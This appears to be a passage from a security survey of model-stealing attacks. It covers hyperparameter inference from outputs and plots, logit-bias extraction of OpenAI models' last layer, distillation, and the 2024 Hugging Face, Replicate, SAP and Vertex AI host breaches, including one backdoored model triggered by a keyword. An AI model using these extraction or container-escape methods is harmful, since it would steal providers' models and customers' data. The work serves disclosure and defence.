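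Eilertsen and colleagues varied the learning rate between 0.0002 and 0.005 but left it out of the settings they tried to predict, even though it is one of the settings developers spend the most effort on.

### Traces in answers and published plots

An attacker can also look for these traces without the weights. In *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (2017), Oh, Augustin and colleagues trained 10,000 small networks to recognise handwritten digits, varying the architecture, the optimiser, the batch size and the amount of training data. They sent the same 100 images to each network, trained a classifier to infer the settings from the output probabilities, and tested it on 1,000 networks it hadn't seen. Training all the networks took about 40 days on one graphics processor, but examining a new network then took only 100 queries.

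Architectural hyperparameters were the easiest to infer. The classifier could tell with about 95% accuracy whether a network used dropout, which switches off random units during training, and whether it used max pooling, which shrinks an image by keeping the largest value in each small region. It identified the optimiser 71.8% of the time and the batch size 50.4% of the time. Each had three options, so random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. All the networks had a learning rate of 0.1, so this experiment couldn't test whether learning rates can be inferred either.

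Withholding probabilities hinders this attack much more than it hinders the extraction of weights. When the networks returned only the most likely digit, accuracy averaged 39.5% over all twelve properties, barely above the 34.9% expected from guessing. Good digit classifiers nearly always give the same label, so labels give little evidence of how each network was trained. But Oh and colleagues also designed images to make different kinds of network give different labels, and a single such image revealed whether a network used max pooling 94.8% of the time. The technique was much less accurate for training hyperparameters, at 45.7% for the optimiser and 37.0% for the batch size.

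The attack also works less well when the target differs from the networks the attacker trained. When Oh and colleagues tested the classifier on networks whose optimiser and batch size were both absent from its training data, it kept 64% of its advantage over guessing in predicting their other properties. An unusual design would probably be harder to infer than a standard one.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2023), in *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Words*, worked from two kinds of plot that developers often publish, without querying the target. A loss curve shows the error falling during training, and a t-SNE plot is a scatter plot in which inputs that the network treats similarly appear close together. For each of three image data sets, they trained 2,250 networks, drew their plots and trained an image classifier to infer the networks' settings from the plots.

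| What the attacker sees | Optimiser identified (by guessing) | Batch size identified (by guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 answers with probabilities (Oh and colleagues) | 71.8% (33.3%) | 50.4% (33.3%) |
| 100 answers with labels only (Oh and colleagues) | 36.1% (33.3%) | 35.3% (33.3%) |
| One t-SNE plot (Zhang and colleagues) | 96.1% (50%) | 60.5% (25%) |
| One loss curve (Zhang and colleagues) | 98.4% (50%) | 91.4% (25%) |

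The loss curve probably reveals so much because it shows how the loss changed during training as well as its final value. The classifier relied mostly on the first two passes through the data, when networks with different settings improve at visibly different speeds.

The results for plots come from conditions that favoured the attacker. Most of the networks were well-known designs that the researchers fine-tuned, and the attacker knew what kind of data the target was trained on. On custom-built networks, accuracy from t-SNE plots fell to 70.3% for the optimiser and 37.8% for the batch size. Accuracy fell even further when the data set changed. A classifier trained on plots from one data set identified the network's design from another data set's plots only 22.9% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Adding a few plots from the new data set raised this to 60.3%.

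Altering the plots gave little lasting protection. Zhang and colleagues smoothed the loss curves by averaging neighbouring points, which cut the attacker's accuracy at identifying a network's design from 86.8% to 44.5%. When the attacker also trained on smoothed curves, accuracy rose again to 84.1%. Adding noise to the t-SNE plots failed in much the same way. A company that wants to keep its settings secret would do better not to publish the loss curve.

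It's not clear how much an attacker gains from knowing these settings. Zhang and colleagues used them to choose a similar network and developed adversarial examples on it. These examples fooled the target 54.1% of the time, against 50.6% for examples developed on a randomly chosen network. The results varied so much between targets that the difference may not mean much.

### The size of a fine-tuning set

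Fine-tuning can leave evidence of how much data the owner used. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (Salama, Kahana and colleagues, 2024) studied adapters for Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. LoRA, the most common kind of adapter, stores the change to each large table of weights as the product of two much smaller tables.

Salama and colleagues noticed that adapters trained on fewer images contained larger changes, probably because a model overfits a tiny data set faster. They summarised the change in each layer by its singular values, which measure how strongly it acts in different directions. To estimate the size of an unknown training set, they compared each layer with the same layer in 90 adapters trained on known numbers of images. They recorded the training set size of the closest match for each layer and took the most common size as their estimate.

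For sets of one to six images, the estimate was off by 0.36 images on average. For larger sets, it was right 86% of the time, but the only possible answers were 1, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 images. Knowing the number of images can help someone trying to reconstruct the training set, because they otherwise can't know when they have found them all.

Training on mirror images as well as the originals reduced the attack's accuracy to about 60%. This defence is easy to apply, but an attacker who prepared comparison adapters in the same way might recover some of the lost accuracy, as happened with the smoothed loss curves.

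In the main tests, the comparison adapters and the targets were trained with the same settings. A company's adapter could have been trained with any learning rate and any number of steps, and both affect how far the weights move. An adapter trained on 10 images at a low learning rate might look like one trained on 50 at a higher rate, much as two different learning rates led to the same weight of 0.722. When Salama and colleagues changed only the batch size, accuracy fell modestly, from 86.1% to 81.5%. They would need to vary several settings at once to show how well the method works on an adapter of unknown origin.

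### What this implies for language models

Wang and Gong's calculation is poorly suited to large language models. Developers normally stop training well before the weights reach a minimum, and an attacker would need the complete training text. Many developers also use the AdamW optimiser, which shrinks the weights in a separate step, so the finished weights needn't minimise any formula of the form L + λJ.

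Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *(A)iSpy*, recovered the learning rate, batch size and other settings of several language models exactly, but only because a compromised software library had hidden those settings in the models during training. The attacker had to sabotage the training process, so the result doesn't show that the settings can be recovered from an ordinary model.

Statistical inference might work for small adapters. Salama and colleagues needed only 90 examples for comparison, and a company or university could afford to fine-tune a few hundred adapters with known learning rates. Doing the same for models trained from scratch would require hundreds of large training runs, which would cost far more than searching for good settings.

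Any such result would also have to beat an informed guess about common practice, which is harder than beating random choice. Developers often copy published recipes, so someone who guesses AdamW and a common learning rate may be right without examining the model. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) raises the same problem for language models asked to identify a network's training data from its weights, because a correct answer may come from what the language model already knows about popular data sets.

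## Extracting the last layer of OpenAI's language models, 2024

The last layer of a large language model is linear, much like the Amazon models that researchers copied by equation solving in 2016. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this linearity to recover the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada for $4 and babbage for $12. They had OpenAI's permission, but needed only the access that any paying customer had.

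### Many scores from a short vector

A language model generates text one token at a time, each a word or part of one. At each step, the network condenses the text so far into a list of h numbers called the hidden vector. The last layer multiplies this vector by a matrix W, which has one row of weights for every token in the vocabulary. This produces one score per token, called a logit, and a fixed formula called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. The number h is the model's width, an architectural hyperparameter that OpenAI had not confirmed for these models.

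A model's vocabulary is usually much larger than its width. For example, the largest model in Meta's first LLaMA family has a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. A toy model with a width of two and a vocabulary of four shows why the difference matters.

| Token | Row of W | Logits for hidden vector (3, 1) | Logits for (1, 2) | Logits for (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
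| no | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| maybe | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| never | (2, −1) | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Suppose an attacker sees only the three columns of logits. The third column is the first minus the second, and any further column would also be a combination of the first two, because the hidden vector behind it has only two numbers. The table's rank is the largest number of columns that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others. Here it is two, the same as the width. Against a real model, the attacker collects logits for different prompts until each new column is a combination of earlier ones, which happens after h columns, where h is the model's width.

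Real answers contain rounding errors, so they are never exact combinations of each other. Singular value decomposition handles this by giving each independent pattern in the table a strength, called its singular value. The first h values are large and the rest are close to zero, so the attacker finds h by looking for the sharpest drop.

The same answers also reveal the matrix W, but only as the product W·G, where G is an unknown invertible h × h matrix. In the first two columns of logits, the row for "yes" is (3, 1) instead of (1, 0), and the row for "no" is (1, 2) instead of (0, 1). The relations between rows are preserved, so the row for "maybe" is still the sum of the rows for "yes" and "no".

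No query can reveal G, because a model with a different last layer could give the same outputs if its earlier layers produced different hidden vectors. For example, a model whose last layer consists of those first two columns would output 3, 1, 4, 5 for the hidden vector (1, 0), just as the original does for (3, 1). In the largest LLaMA model, W has 262 million weights and G has 67 million, so about a quarter of the information in W cannot be recovered.

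### Rebuilding the logits from a few log-probabilities

Commercial APIs did not return full lists of logits. In January 2024, OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities, for the five most likely tokens. It also accepted a "logit bias", a number between −100 and 100 that the user could add to the logits of up to 300 tokens. Developers used the bias to ban words or limit the model to permitted answers. By combining these two features, a user could recover every logit relative to the others.

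A token's log-probability is its logit minus an amount that is the same for every token in that answer, so the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits. Suppose the toy model has the logits 3, 1, 4, 5 and its API shows only the top two tokens. "No" has the lowest logit, so it doesn't appear. The attacker adds a bias of 10 to its logit, and the API now returns −0.004 for "no" and −6.004 for "never". With the bias, the logit of "no" is 6 above that of "never", so without the bias it is 4 below.

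With five log-probabilities per answer, each query reveals the logits of four new tokens and uses the fifth token as a reference. A complete set of logits for a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 queries. Someone who wants only the width, h, needs slightly more than h tokens per prompt. Carlini and colleagues also saved queries by using the bias to make the model repeat one token. Each repetition lengthened the prompt, so a single query returned data for several prompts.

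The attacker still doesn't learn the absolute level of the logits, because 3, 1, 4, 5 and 13, 11, 14, 15 give identical probabilities.

### Results on OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues first tested the method on six open models, where they could check the answers. They found the width to within one unit for five of them. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768, and they found on further analysis that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions. After the best possible alignment, the typical error in a recovered weight was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with about 0.02 for a matrix of random starting weights.

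They then turned to five OpenAI models.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the full matrix | Typical error per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 | 0.0005 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 | 0.0007 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) | Not extracted |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) | Not extracted |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) | Not extracted |

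OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right and asked the researchers not to publish the two GPT-3.5 widths. The researchers deleted the data afterwards. They also used the singular values of ada and babbage to determine which of two common methods the models use to normalise their hidden vectors, another architectural hyperparameter.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) found the weakness independently. For *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, they collected nearly 6,000 full answers from a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024. The singular values dropped between the 4,600th and 4,650th. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers often choose powers of two and faulty answers would make the model look wider than it is. They noted that known models of that width have around seven billion parameters.

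That guess is fairly weak, because babbage-002 has a width of 1,536, which isn't a power of two, and LLaMA models have widths of 5,120 and 6,656. Estimating a model's size from its width is also uncertain, as Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge. Some models contain many alternative blocks of weights and use only a few for each token, so their total number of parameters could be much higher than the estimate.

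### What OpenAI and Google changed

According to the researchers' blog post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they had the idea in 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs. They notified the affected companies in December. OpenAI added log-probabilities to its chat interface that same month, according to its *Changelog*. Google changed its API after a 90-day waiting period, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Anthropic had never offered a logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

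Both companies limited the use of bias and log-probabilities together. On OpenAI's API, the bias still affected which token the model chose, but no longer changed the log-probabilities it returned. The changelog has no entry for this, so developers had to work it out themselves. In the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, one developer described giving a few tokens a bias of 100 so that the API would report log-probabilities for just those tokens. This can be used to measure, for example, how strongly a model prefers "good" to "bad" as the label for a review. After the change, the API reported only the tokens that were already likely. Users in another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, noticed that the list of reported tokens had grown from five to 20, which made up for some of the loss.

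The change made the attack more expensive but still possible, because an attacker can measure logits with the bias alone. In the toy model, the top token switches from "never" to "no" when the bias on "no" passes 4. The attacker finds this point by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it, as in the labels-only attacks on smaller networks. The best version that Carlini and colleagues tested adjusts the bias on many tokens at once and takes 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times as many as with log-probabilities. At that rate, extracting the matrix of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct might cost $30,000 instead of $2,000. That price would deter a hobbyist but probably not a rival company that had a use for the matrix.

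Removing the logit bias altogether would stop all of these attacks, but users would lose more. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) describes a technique that would also stop working, which adapts a closed model by learning one fixed list of biases and adding it at every step, for example to shorten the model's reasoning. Carlini and colleagues suggest a compromise in which users can ban tokens but can't adjust their scores. This would preserve the most common use of the logit bias, and seems better than either extreme.

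Adding random noise to the logits hides the matrix better than it hides the width. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, tested this on a toy model with a width of 64. The error in the recovered matrix grew in proportion to the noise, but the singular values still dropped at exactly 64 even when the noise was as large as the logits. To hide the width, a provider can instead add columns to the matrix and feed them random numbers. Carlini and colleagues did this to make GPT-2 Small look 1,024 units wide.

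### Log-probabilities in 2026

By 2026, log-probabilities were hard to get from the newest commercial models. OpenAI's API generally refused them for models that reason before answering, a restriction that users in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* traced to o1-preview, released in September 2024. Some models returned them when developers switched the reasoning off. In tests posted in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* around March 2026, GPT-5.1 returned log-probabilities for up to five candidate tokens. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned them for the chosen token, but requests for two or more candidates failed with a server error. GPT-5.4 later accepted a request for 20, while its smaller version still failed.

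Google's support for logprobs has been intermittent. Developers reported in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* that the feature disappeared from Gemini 2.5 in late October 2025 without an announcement. It also stopped working on previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, according to *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*. A later thread, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, describes it as working on Gemini 2.5 Flash but not on 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. Neither company seems to have told these developers why, so theft may not have been the main concern.

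In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues inferred the number format of a model's logits from just 20 log-probabilities in a single answer. Log-probabilities are logits that have all been shifted by the same amount, so they searched for a shift that would turn all 20 back into numbers that a given format can represent. They found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format.

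### What later attacks add

Two later papers describe ways to fill in parts of the last layer that the 2024 attack leaves unknown. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, used rounding to recover the absolute level of the logits from only the bias and the identity of the chosen token. For example, a computer that keeps three digits can distinguish 9.90 from 9.92 but rounds 10.02 to 10.0. Two tokens have logits of 9.80 and 9.50, and the attacker adds 0.20 to the first and 0.52 to the second. The sums should be 10.00 and 10.02, but the computer stores both as 10.0 and chooses the first token if it breaks ties in that token's favor. If both logits had been 0.10 lower, the sums would have been 9.90 and 9.92, and the computer would have chosen the second token. The attacker can therefore tell the two cases apart, even though the model's ordinary probabilities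 are the same in both.

Chen and Gong needed at most 52 queries to find the exact logits of a pair of tokens, given a known range of possible values. They also recovered the complete last layer of a small model, 512 tokens by 64 units, up to the usual unknown transformation. Their basic method works only if the service always picks the top token and calculates identical logits for the same query. OpenAI's API did not meet the second condition in 2024, when Finlayson and colleagues found that the same query could return different values. The attack also gives the attacker only one missing number for each column of the matrix. Providers can prevent it by subtracting the largest logit from all the others before they add the bias. In Chen and Gong's controlled tests, this removed every difference the attacker could have used.

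The other improvement reduces the unknown transformation to a rotation, but it is much too expensive for a large model. Most language models scale their hidden vectors to a fixed length, so the vectors lie on a sphere, which the last layer stretches into a high-dimensional ellipse. An attacker who works out the ellipse's exact shape knows W up to a rotation. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) estimates that collecting enough answers would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,699 for gpt-3.5-turbo, and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the paper's rough extrapolation puts the computing time at thousands of years.

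Nobody has extended the attack to the layers below, which are not linear. Khilar argues that many of the weights in those layers don't affect the outputs. In a toy example, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one lower matrix could change without affecting any answer, because they act only on directions that the inputs never use. That share follows from the example's design, in which the inputs vary in only 8 of 64 dimensions. The inputs to a real model's layers probably vary in many more, so fewer of the weights would be hidden in this way.

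### How little of the model this is

The last layer of the largest LLaMA model accounts for about 0.4% of its 65 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has a larger vocabulary, which raises the share to about 1.5%. The share is substantial only in tiny models. For example, it is 37% in Pythia-70M, an open model with 70 million parameters and a vocabulary of about 50,000.

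An attacker can't run a language model with the last layer alone, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of stealing it. The width helps in estimating the size of a competitor's model. The attack reveals no training hyperparameters. It mattered mainly because it showed that an outsider could obtain exact information about a commercial language model's weights for a few dollars, which most researchers had thought impractical.

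### Copying behaviour by distillation

A competitor who wants a language model's abilities can distil it by training another model on its answers. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), three US agencies accused six China-based AI firms in September 2026 of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Two years earlier, Carlini's team wrote in their blog post that distilling a model generally wouldn't be cheaper than training one's own.

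Suppose a firm sends a model a million programming problems and trains its own model to produce the same solutions. The firm's model may become much better at programming and pick up the original's style and some of its mistakes. It will probably improve much less on subjects the firm didn't ask about. The firm doesn't learn the original's width, training hyperparameters or training data, and its own model can have any architecture.

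The restrictions of 2024 do little against distillation, which needs only the text that every customer receives. Log-probabilities would help, because they also give the probabilities of tokens the model didn't output, but a firm can distill a model without them. The technique is also ordinary. OpenAI has offered it as a product since October 2024, so that customers can train its smaller models on the answers of its larger ones. The provider objects to a firm's purpose in using it, which isn't visible in any single request.

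### Detecting a campaign

The last-layer attack should be fairly easy to recognise in a provider's records, because it involves sending the same prompt thousands of times with different biases. A provider could cap the number of biased queries per prompt, but Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker could spread the queries over many accounts. To enforce the cap, the provider would then have to pool all users' queries, which would create privacy risks.

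Distillation is harder to spot, because each request can look like normal use. If 1,000 accounts each send 500 requests a day, they collect 15 million answers in a month, and none stands out as a heavy user. The provider has to look for links between accounts, such as shared payment details, the same network addresses or prompts built from one template. It can also look at what the requests cover, since customers usually ask about what their business needs, while someone building a training set may work through a subject systematically.

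None of these signs is conclusive. A company processing a large archive of documents also sends huge numbers of similar prompts, and a university testing the model may work through subjects just as systematically. Resellers make detection harder because the provider sees a single business account that may serve thousands of users. OpenAI lets business customers attach an identifier for each end user to their requests, but a reseller that is part of the campaign could invent the identifiers. Blocking accounts does not recover the answers they have already collected.

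### Showing that a model was copied

A model's owner who suspects copying can look for evidence in the suspected copy. The kind of evidence that works depends on whether the copier took the model's weights or only its answers.

A text watermark is the most promising method against distillation. In one common design, the provider secretly divides the vocabulary into two halves at each step and slightly favours one of them. An ordinary 1,000-token text contains about 500 tokens from the favoured halves, typically varying by only about 16 either way, so a count of 600 is extremely unlikely to occur by chance. Finlayson and colleagues note that developers can also train a model to produce such a watermark by itself, which suggests that a model distilled from watermarked answers could inherit a weaker version of the pattern. A careful copier might remove the watermark by having a different model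 paraphrase the answers first.

A fingerprint trained into the model is better suited to detecting stolen weights. The owner trains the model to give an unusual reply to a secret prompt, then sends that prompt to the suspect model. Someone who copied the weights probably copied the reply too, unless further training erased it. Someone who distilled the model most likely never sent the secret prompt, so their version would not have learned the reply.

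The last layer also gives every model a fingerprint, with no preparation by the owner. In the toy model, the logit of "maybe" is always the sum of the logits of "yes" and "no". If a suspect service returns 2 for "yes", 2 for "no" and 5 for "maybe", that answer came from a different model. Finlayson and colleagues showed that relations of this kind could distinguish a version of Pythia-70M from the versions saved just before and just after it during training. An outsider who has extracted these relations can fake an answer that satisfies them. Faking one that also lies on the model's ellipse is much harder, because the ellipse is hard to find.

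This sensitivity makes the natural fingerprint useful for identifying an exact copy but easy to evade, since a little fine-tuning of the last layer changes it. The test can't detect distillation, because a distilled model has its own last layer and so its own fingerprint. The test also needs log-probabilities, so the restrictions that protect a provider's last layer make it harder for outsiders to check which model the provider is running.

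## Malicious models on shared hosting: Hugging Face, Replicate and Vertex AI

Companies that host models usually let customers upload their own, and an uploaded model can contain a program. In 2024, researchers at two security companies used this to get past the security barriers at four hosts. Wiz reached other customers' data at Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP. Unit 42 copied every model deployed in a project on Google's Vertex AI, but the project was its own. Both teams were doing research and reported the faults to the hosts, whereas the 2026 intrusion at Fireworks AI was criminal.

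### How a model can run code

Many developers save models with pickle, a standard Python format. A saved model needs little more than a long list of numbers, but a pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can include calls to any function on the computer. Loading the file runs the instructions, so an attacker can add unrelated code to a working model and upload the result as an ordinary model.

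Other hosts accept containers, which are packages that hold a program and the software it needs. The host runs whatever program is inside. Training services can't avoid running customers' code, because that is their purpose.

Hosts try to confine a model's code to its own container. They fail if the code can obtain an identity with more permissions than the customer has, or if it can reach a service that all customers share.

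People have uploaded pickle files that attack whoever downloads them. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes a batch of flagged models on Hugging Face, about 20% of which opened a connection that could give a stranger access to the user's computer. Many seem to have come from a South Korean research network, so security researchers may have made them.

### Hugging Face, April 2024

Hugging Face runs the best-known site for sharing models. Its Inference API let users run a model on Hugging Face's servers. Researchers at Wiz copied GPT-2, added code to its pickle file and uploaded it as a private model. When they sent it a question, the server loaded the file and ran their code. They also made a version that answered ordinary questions normally but ran commands when it received a secret keyword.

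The code ran in a container on a cluster (a group of machines managed together) that Hugging Face rented from Amazon. Each machine in the cluster gets its credentials from an internal address called the metadata service. A customer's model doesn't need those credentials, but it was able to request them. With them, the researchers could list the containers in the cluster and read secrets that would have let them move further into it. Wiz calls this a fairly common misconfiguration, or insecure default, of Amazon's cluster service.

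Wiz found another flaw in Spaces, where Hugging Face hosts customers' applications. Finished applications ran in a tightly restricted environment, but the researchers could also run code earlier, while Hugging Face was building the application's container. The build machine had access to a registry that also stored other customers' containers. It could read and overwrite all of them, so an attacker could have replaced another customer's application with an altered version.

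Wiz's accounts differ slightly on what access its researchers gained. In the main account, Wiz wrote that they "could gain" access to other customers' models. In a shorter incident entry, it wrote that they did gain access to other customers' models, applications and datasets.

Hugging Face replied that it had resolved all the issues related to the attack and had put stronger barriers around the areas where models run. It considered banning pickle but decided against it for the moment because so many people still used the format. It did not say whether anyone else had exploited the faults. TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) reported that two months later Hugging Face detected suspicious activity in Spaces and had to reset keys and tokens, but did not link this to Wiz's findings.

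### Replicate, May 2024

Replicate hosts models that customers upload as containers. Wiz's container had no identity in Replicate's cluster and couldn't easily break out onto the host machine, so the method used at Hugging Face would not have worked. But it shared a network connection with director, Replicate's program for passing requests to the model. Director's traffic was unencrypted, and the container had enough network permissions to read it.

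The traffic went to a queue that held requests from many customers. The queue required a password, which the researchers didn't have, but director's open connection was already authenticated, so they inserted their own messages into it. They tested this on a request from a second account of their own. They redirected the request's input and output to a server they controlled, and showed that they could change the output.

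Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* concludes that an attacker could have read customers' prompts and results and sent queries to their private models. The attack did not expose the weights directly, but it would have given the attacker the same query access to a private model as a paying user, which is enough to solve for the weights of a logistic model or to distil a language model. The owner of a private model may not be watching for this kind of extraction, since only its own staff are supposed to be able to query the model.

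Replicate engineers nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke explain in *Shared network vulnerability disclosure* that they knew internal traffic needed encryption but thought network isolation gave them more time to add it. They had missed that the model and director shared a network. On February 2, 2024, less than 24 hours after consulting Wiz, they removed the network permissions that the attack depended on. By February 20, they had encrypted all internal traffic from the model containers. They found no evidence that anyone had exploited the fault, and Wiz said that no customer data had been compromised.

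### SAP AI Core, July 2024

SAP AI Core is a service on which businesses train and run models. Wiz's *SAPwned* describes an attack that began with an ordinary training job, which could run any code the customer supplied. SAP restricted the job's network access with a proxy, a program that ran beside the job and filtered its traffic but not the proxy's own. SAP also let customers choose which user account on the machine the job ran under, including the proxy's. The researchers ran their job under the proxy's account, so the filter no longer applied to it.

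Several services on the internal network then let the researchers connect without a password. Six shared file stores held code and training data, sorted by customer. A logging service revealed the keys to its storage, which contained logs from customers' jobs. A tool for installing software on the cluster accepted requests from anyone, and they used it to become administrators of the whole cluster.

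Anyone with administrator access could have taken customers' models, data and code. The cluster also stored the keys that training jobs used to fetch data from customers' accounts with other cloud providers, so the damage could have spread beyond SAP. Of Wiz's three cases, this one probably exposed the most training hyperparameters, because it gave access to both training code and job logs.

Wiz reported the faults on January 25, 2024, and SAP fixed the first on February 16. On February 28, Wiz reported two new faults that got around the fix. SAP had fixed all the reported faults by May 15.

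Wiz again said no customer data had been compromised. But Hillai Ben-Sasson, one of the researchers, told TechTarget about the work on all three hosts: "We accessed millions of confidential AI artifacts like models, data sets, code". Both statements can be true if "compromised" means the data reached someone who would misuse it, but customers who assumed that nobody outside the host could open their files were still wrong.

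### ModeLeak on Vertex AI, November 2024

Google runs a customer's deployed models in a "tenant project", one of the separate projects it manages for each customer. For *ModeLeak*, Unit 42 researchers deployed a malicious model in their own test project to find out what else it could reach there. Their research therefore stayed within one customer's resources and did not show that one Google customer could steal from another.

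A model on Vertex AI comes with a container that serves it. The researchers took a harmless model, replaced its container with one of their own and deployed it. The new container ran under the service account that the platform used for predictions. Their attempts to create, change or delete things in the cluster failed because the account had only read permissions there.

Read permissions were enough to steal the models. The account could list the clusters in the tenant project, see which containers were running in each, and download them, including those that served other teams' models. It could also list the project's storage buckets, where the platform had put a copy of every deployed model, and copy the files. The researchers confirmed whose models they had by matching IDs in the file paths to entries in their own model registry.

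The same buckets contained adapters for fine-tuned language models. Google's web console let customers export many ordinary models but greyed out the export button for tuned language models. The service account could still read the adapter files. An adapter works only with the base model it was trained on, so a stolen adapter for a closed model is hard to use. If the base model is public, the thief can combine the two and run the complete fine-tuned model.

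Unit 42 also found a fault in custom training jobs, which ran under an identity called the Custom Code Service Agent. This identity could read, write and delete every storage bucket in the customer's project and read every table in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. An employee with permission to start training jobs could use one to reach this data, even if the employee's own account had no access to it. This would have exposed any checkpoints and training examples in those buckets.

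An outsider would have needed someone in the company to deploy the malicious model, perhaps after finding it in a public repository. An insider with permission to deploy models could have deployed it directly. Unit 42 says Google fixed both faults, but does not describe the fixes or report any real attacks.

### Default permissions in 2026

Google's default permissions remained broad after these fixes. Google Cloud's *Service agents* states that the Custom Code Service Agent automatically receives its role on the whole project. According to Google Cloud, custom training still runs as this agent unless the customer chooses another identity.

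In *Double Agent*, published in January, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) of the security company XM Cyber showed that attackers could still misuse this identity on clusters running Ray, a software library that spreads a computation over many machines. Google's console gave users with the read-only "Viewer" role full control of a cluster's main machine. From there, they could take the Custom Code Service Agent's token, a temporary credential, and use it to read and write storage buckets and BigQuery data. Google replied that the service was "working as intended" but passed the report to its product team.

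Unit 42's *Double Agents*, the March research behind the report in The Hacker News, looked at AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with tools. The researchers deployed an agent with a tool that revealed the credentials of the identity it ran under. By default, this identity could read every storage bucket in the customer's project, including any models and training data stored there. An agent that converts currencies, for example, would need none of that access.

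The researchers also used the credentials to access private Google repositories and download containers that form the core of the agent service. Google confirmed that other controls prevented anyone with these credentials from altering the containers used in production, so an attacker could not have used them to infect other customers.

Google responded by documenting more clearly which identities the platform uses and by advising customers to replace the default with a service account of their own. It also changed the deployment process, and Unit 42 noted that its demonstration code might no longer work.

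This advice would have prevented the theft of data from the buckets, but only for customers who followed it. Google Cloud allows at most 20 custom service accounts per project, region and service, so a company with 50 models in one project can't give each its own account. Batch jobs also still use Google's service agent to access storage, even if the customer has configured a different account.

Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* describes a newer option that gives each agent its own identity. By default, the agent can use little beyond its own logs, memories and sessions and the models it calls. Google also rejects the agent's token outside the environment where the agent runs. Together, these measures would probably have stopped the attack in *Double Agents*. But developers have to request this identity when they create an agent, and agents without it still run under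 a service agent or an ordinary service account. The safer setting should be the default, since developers who have never heard of service agents are unlikely to look for it.

### Which defences would have worked

No single defence would have stopped all four of the main attacks.

| Defence | Hugging Face (Inference API) | Replicate | SAP AI Core | ModeLeak (model theft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting only safetensors files | Yes | No | No | No |
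| Blocking access to the machine's credentials | Yes | No | No | Not practical |
| Limiting each service account to one model | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Separate machines and networks for each customer | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Safetensors is a file format developed at Hugging Face that stores a model's parameters and a description of how they are arranged. Loading such a file doesn't run any code from it. The format would have stopped the malicious GPT-2 if Hugging Face had refused pickle files, but it can't protect a host that accepts containers or training code.

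Scanning files for dangerous code is a weaker substitute. Hugging Face already scanned pickle files in 2024, but still let users run models it had marked as dangerous. VirusTotal (2025), a malware-scanning service, later began working with Hugging Face and adding support for tools that look for risky patterns in model files. These warnings mostly help people who download models, but an attacker who uploads a malicious model to attack the host will ignore them.

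Hugging Face could have kept the machine's credentials away from customers' containers by using a setting Amazon already offered that stops the metadata service's replies from travelling beyond the machine itself. Google couldn't simply do the same in ModeLeak, because the container that serves a model needs credentials to load the weights, but it could have limited those credentials to that model's files. Narrow permissions would have made no difference at Replicate, where the malicious model had no service account.

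Isolation would have helped in more of these cases than any other defence, but ordinary containers are a fairly weak form of it because all the containers on a machine share its operating system. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025) describes a flaw in the NVIDIA software that gives containers access to graphics processors. The flaw allowed a customer's container to read the files of the machine it ran on. Ben-Sasson and Riancho tried it on several hosting services, so their results can be used to compare how well each service was protected once the container had failed.

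Ben-Sasson and Riancho reached no other customer's data on Microsoft's Azure, according to a summary of their 2025 talk, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*. At Replicate, they found the password to the shared queue in the machine's files and used it to get back into the system that Wiz had reached before, but this time Replicate's defenders noticed. At DigitalOcean, they found credentials for a cluster of 727 machines and could reach customers' models, source code and secrets. Ben-Sasson and Ohfeld (2026) attribute these differences to the hosts' architecture and security practices, since the flaw was the same at every host. NVIDIA has since fixed it.

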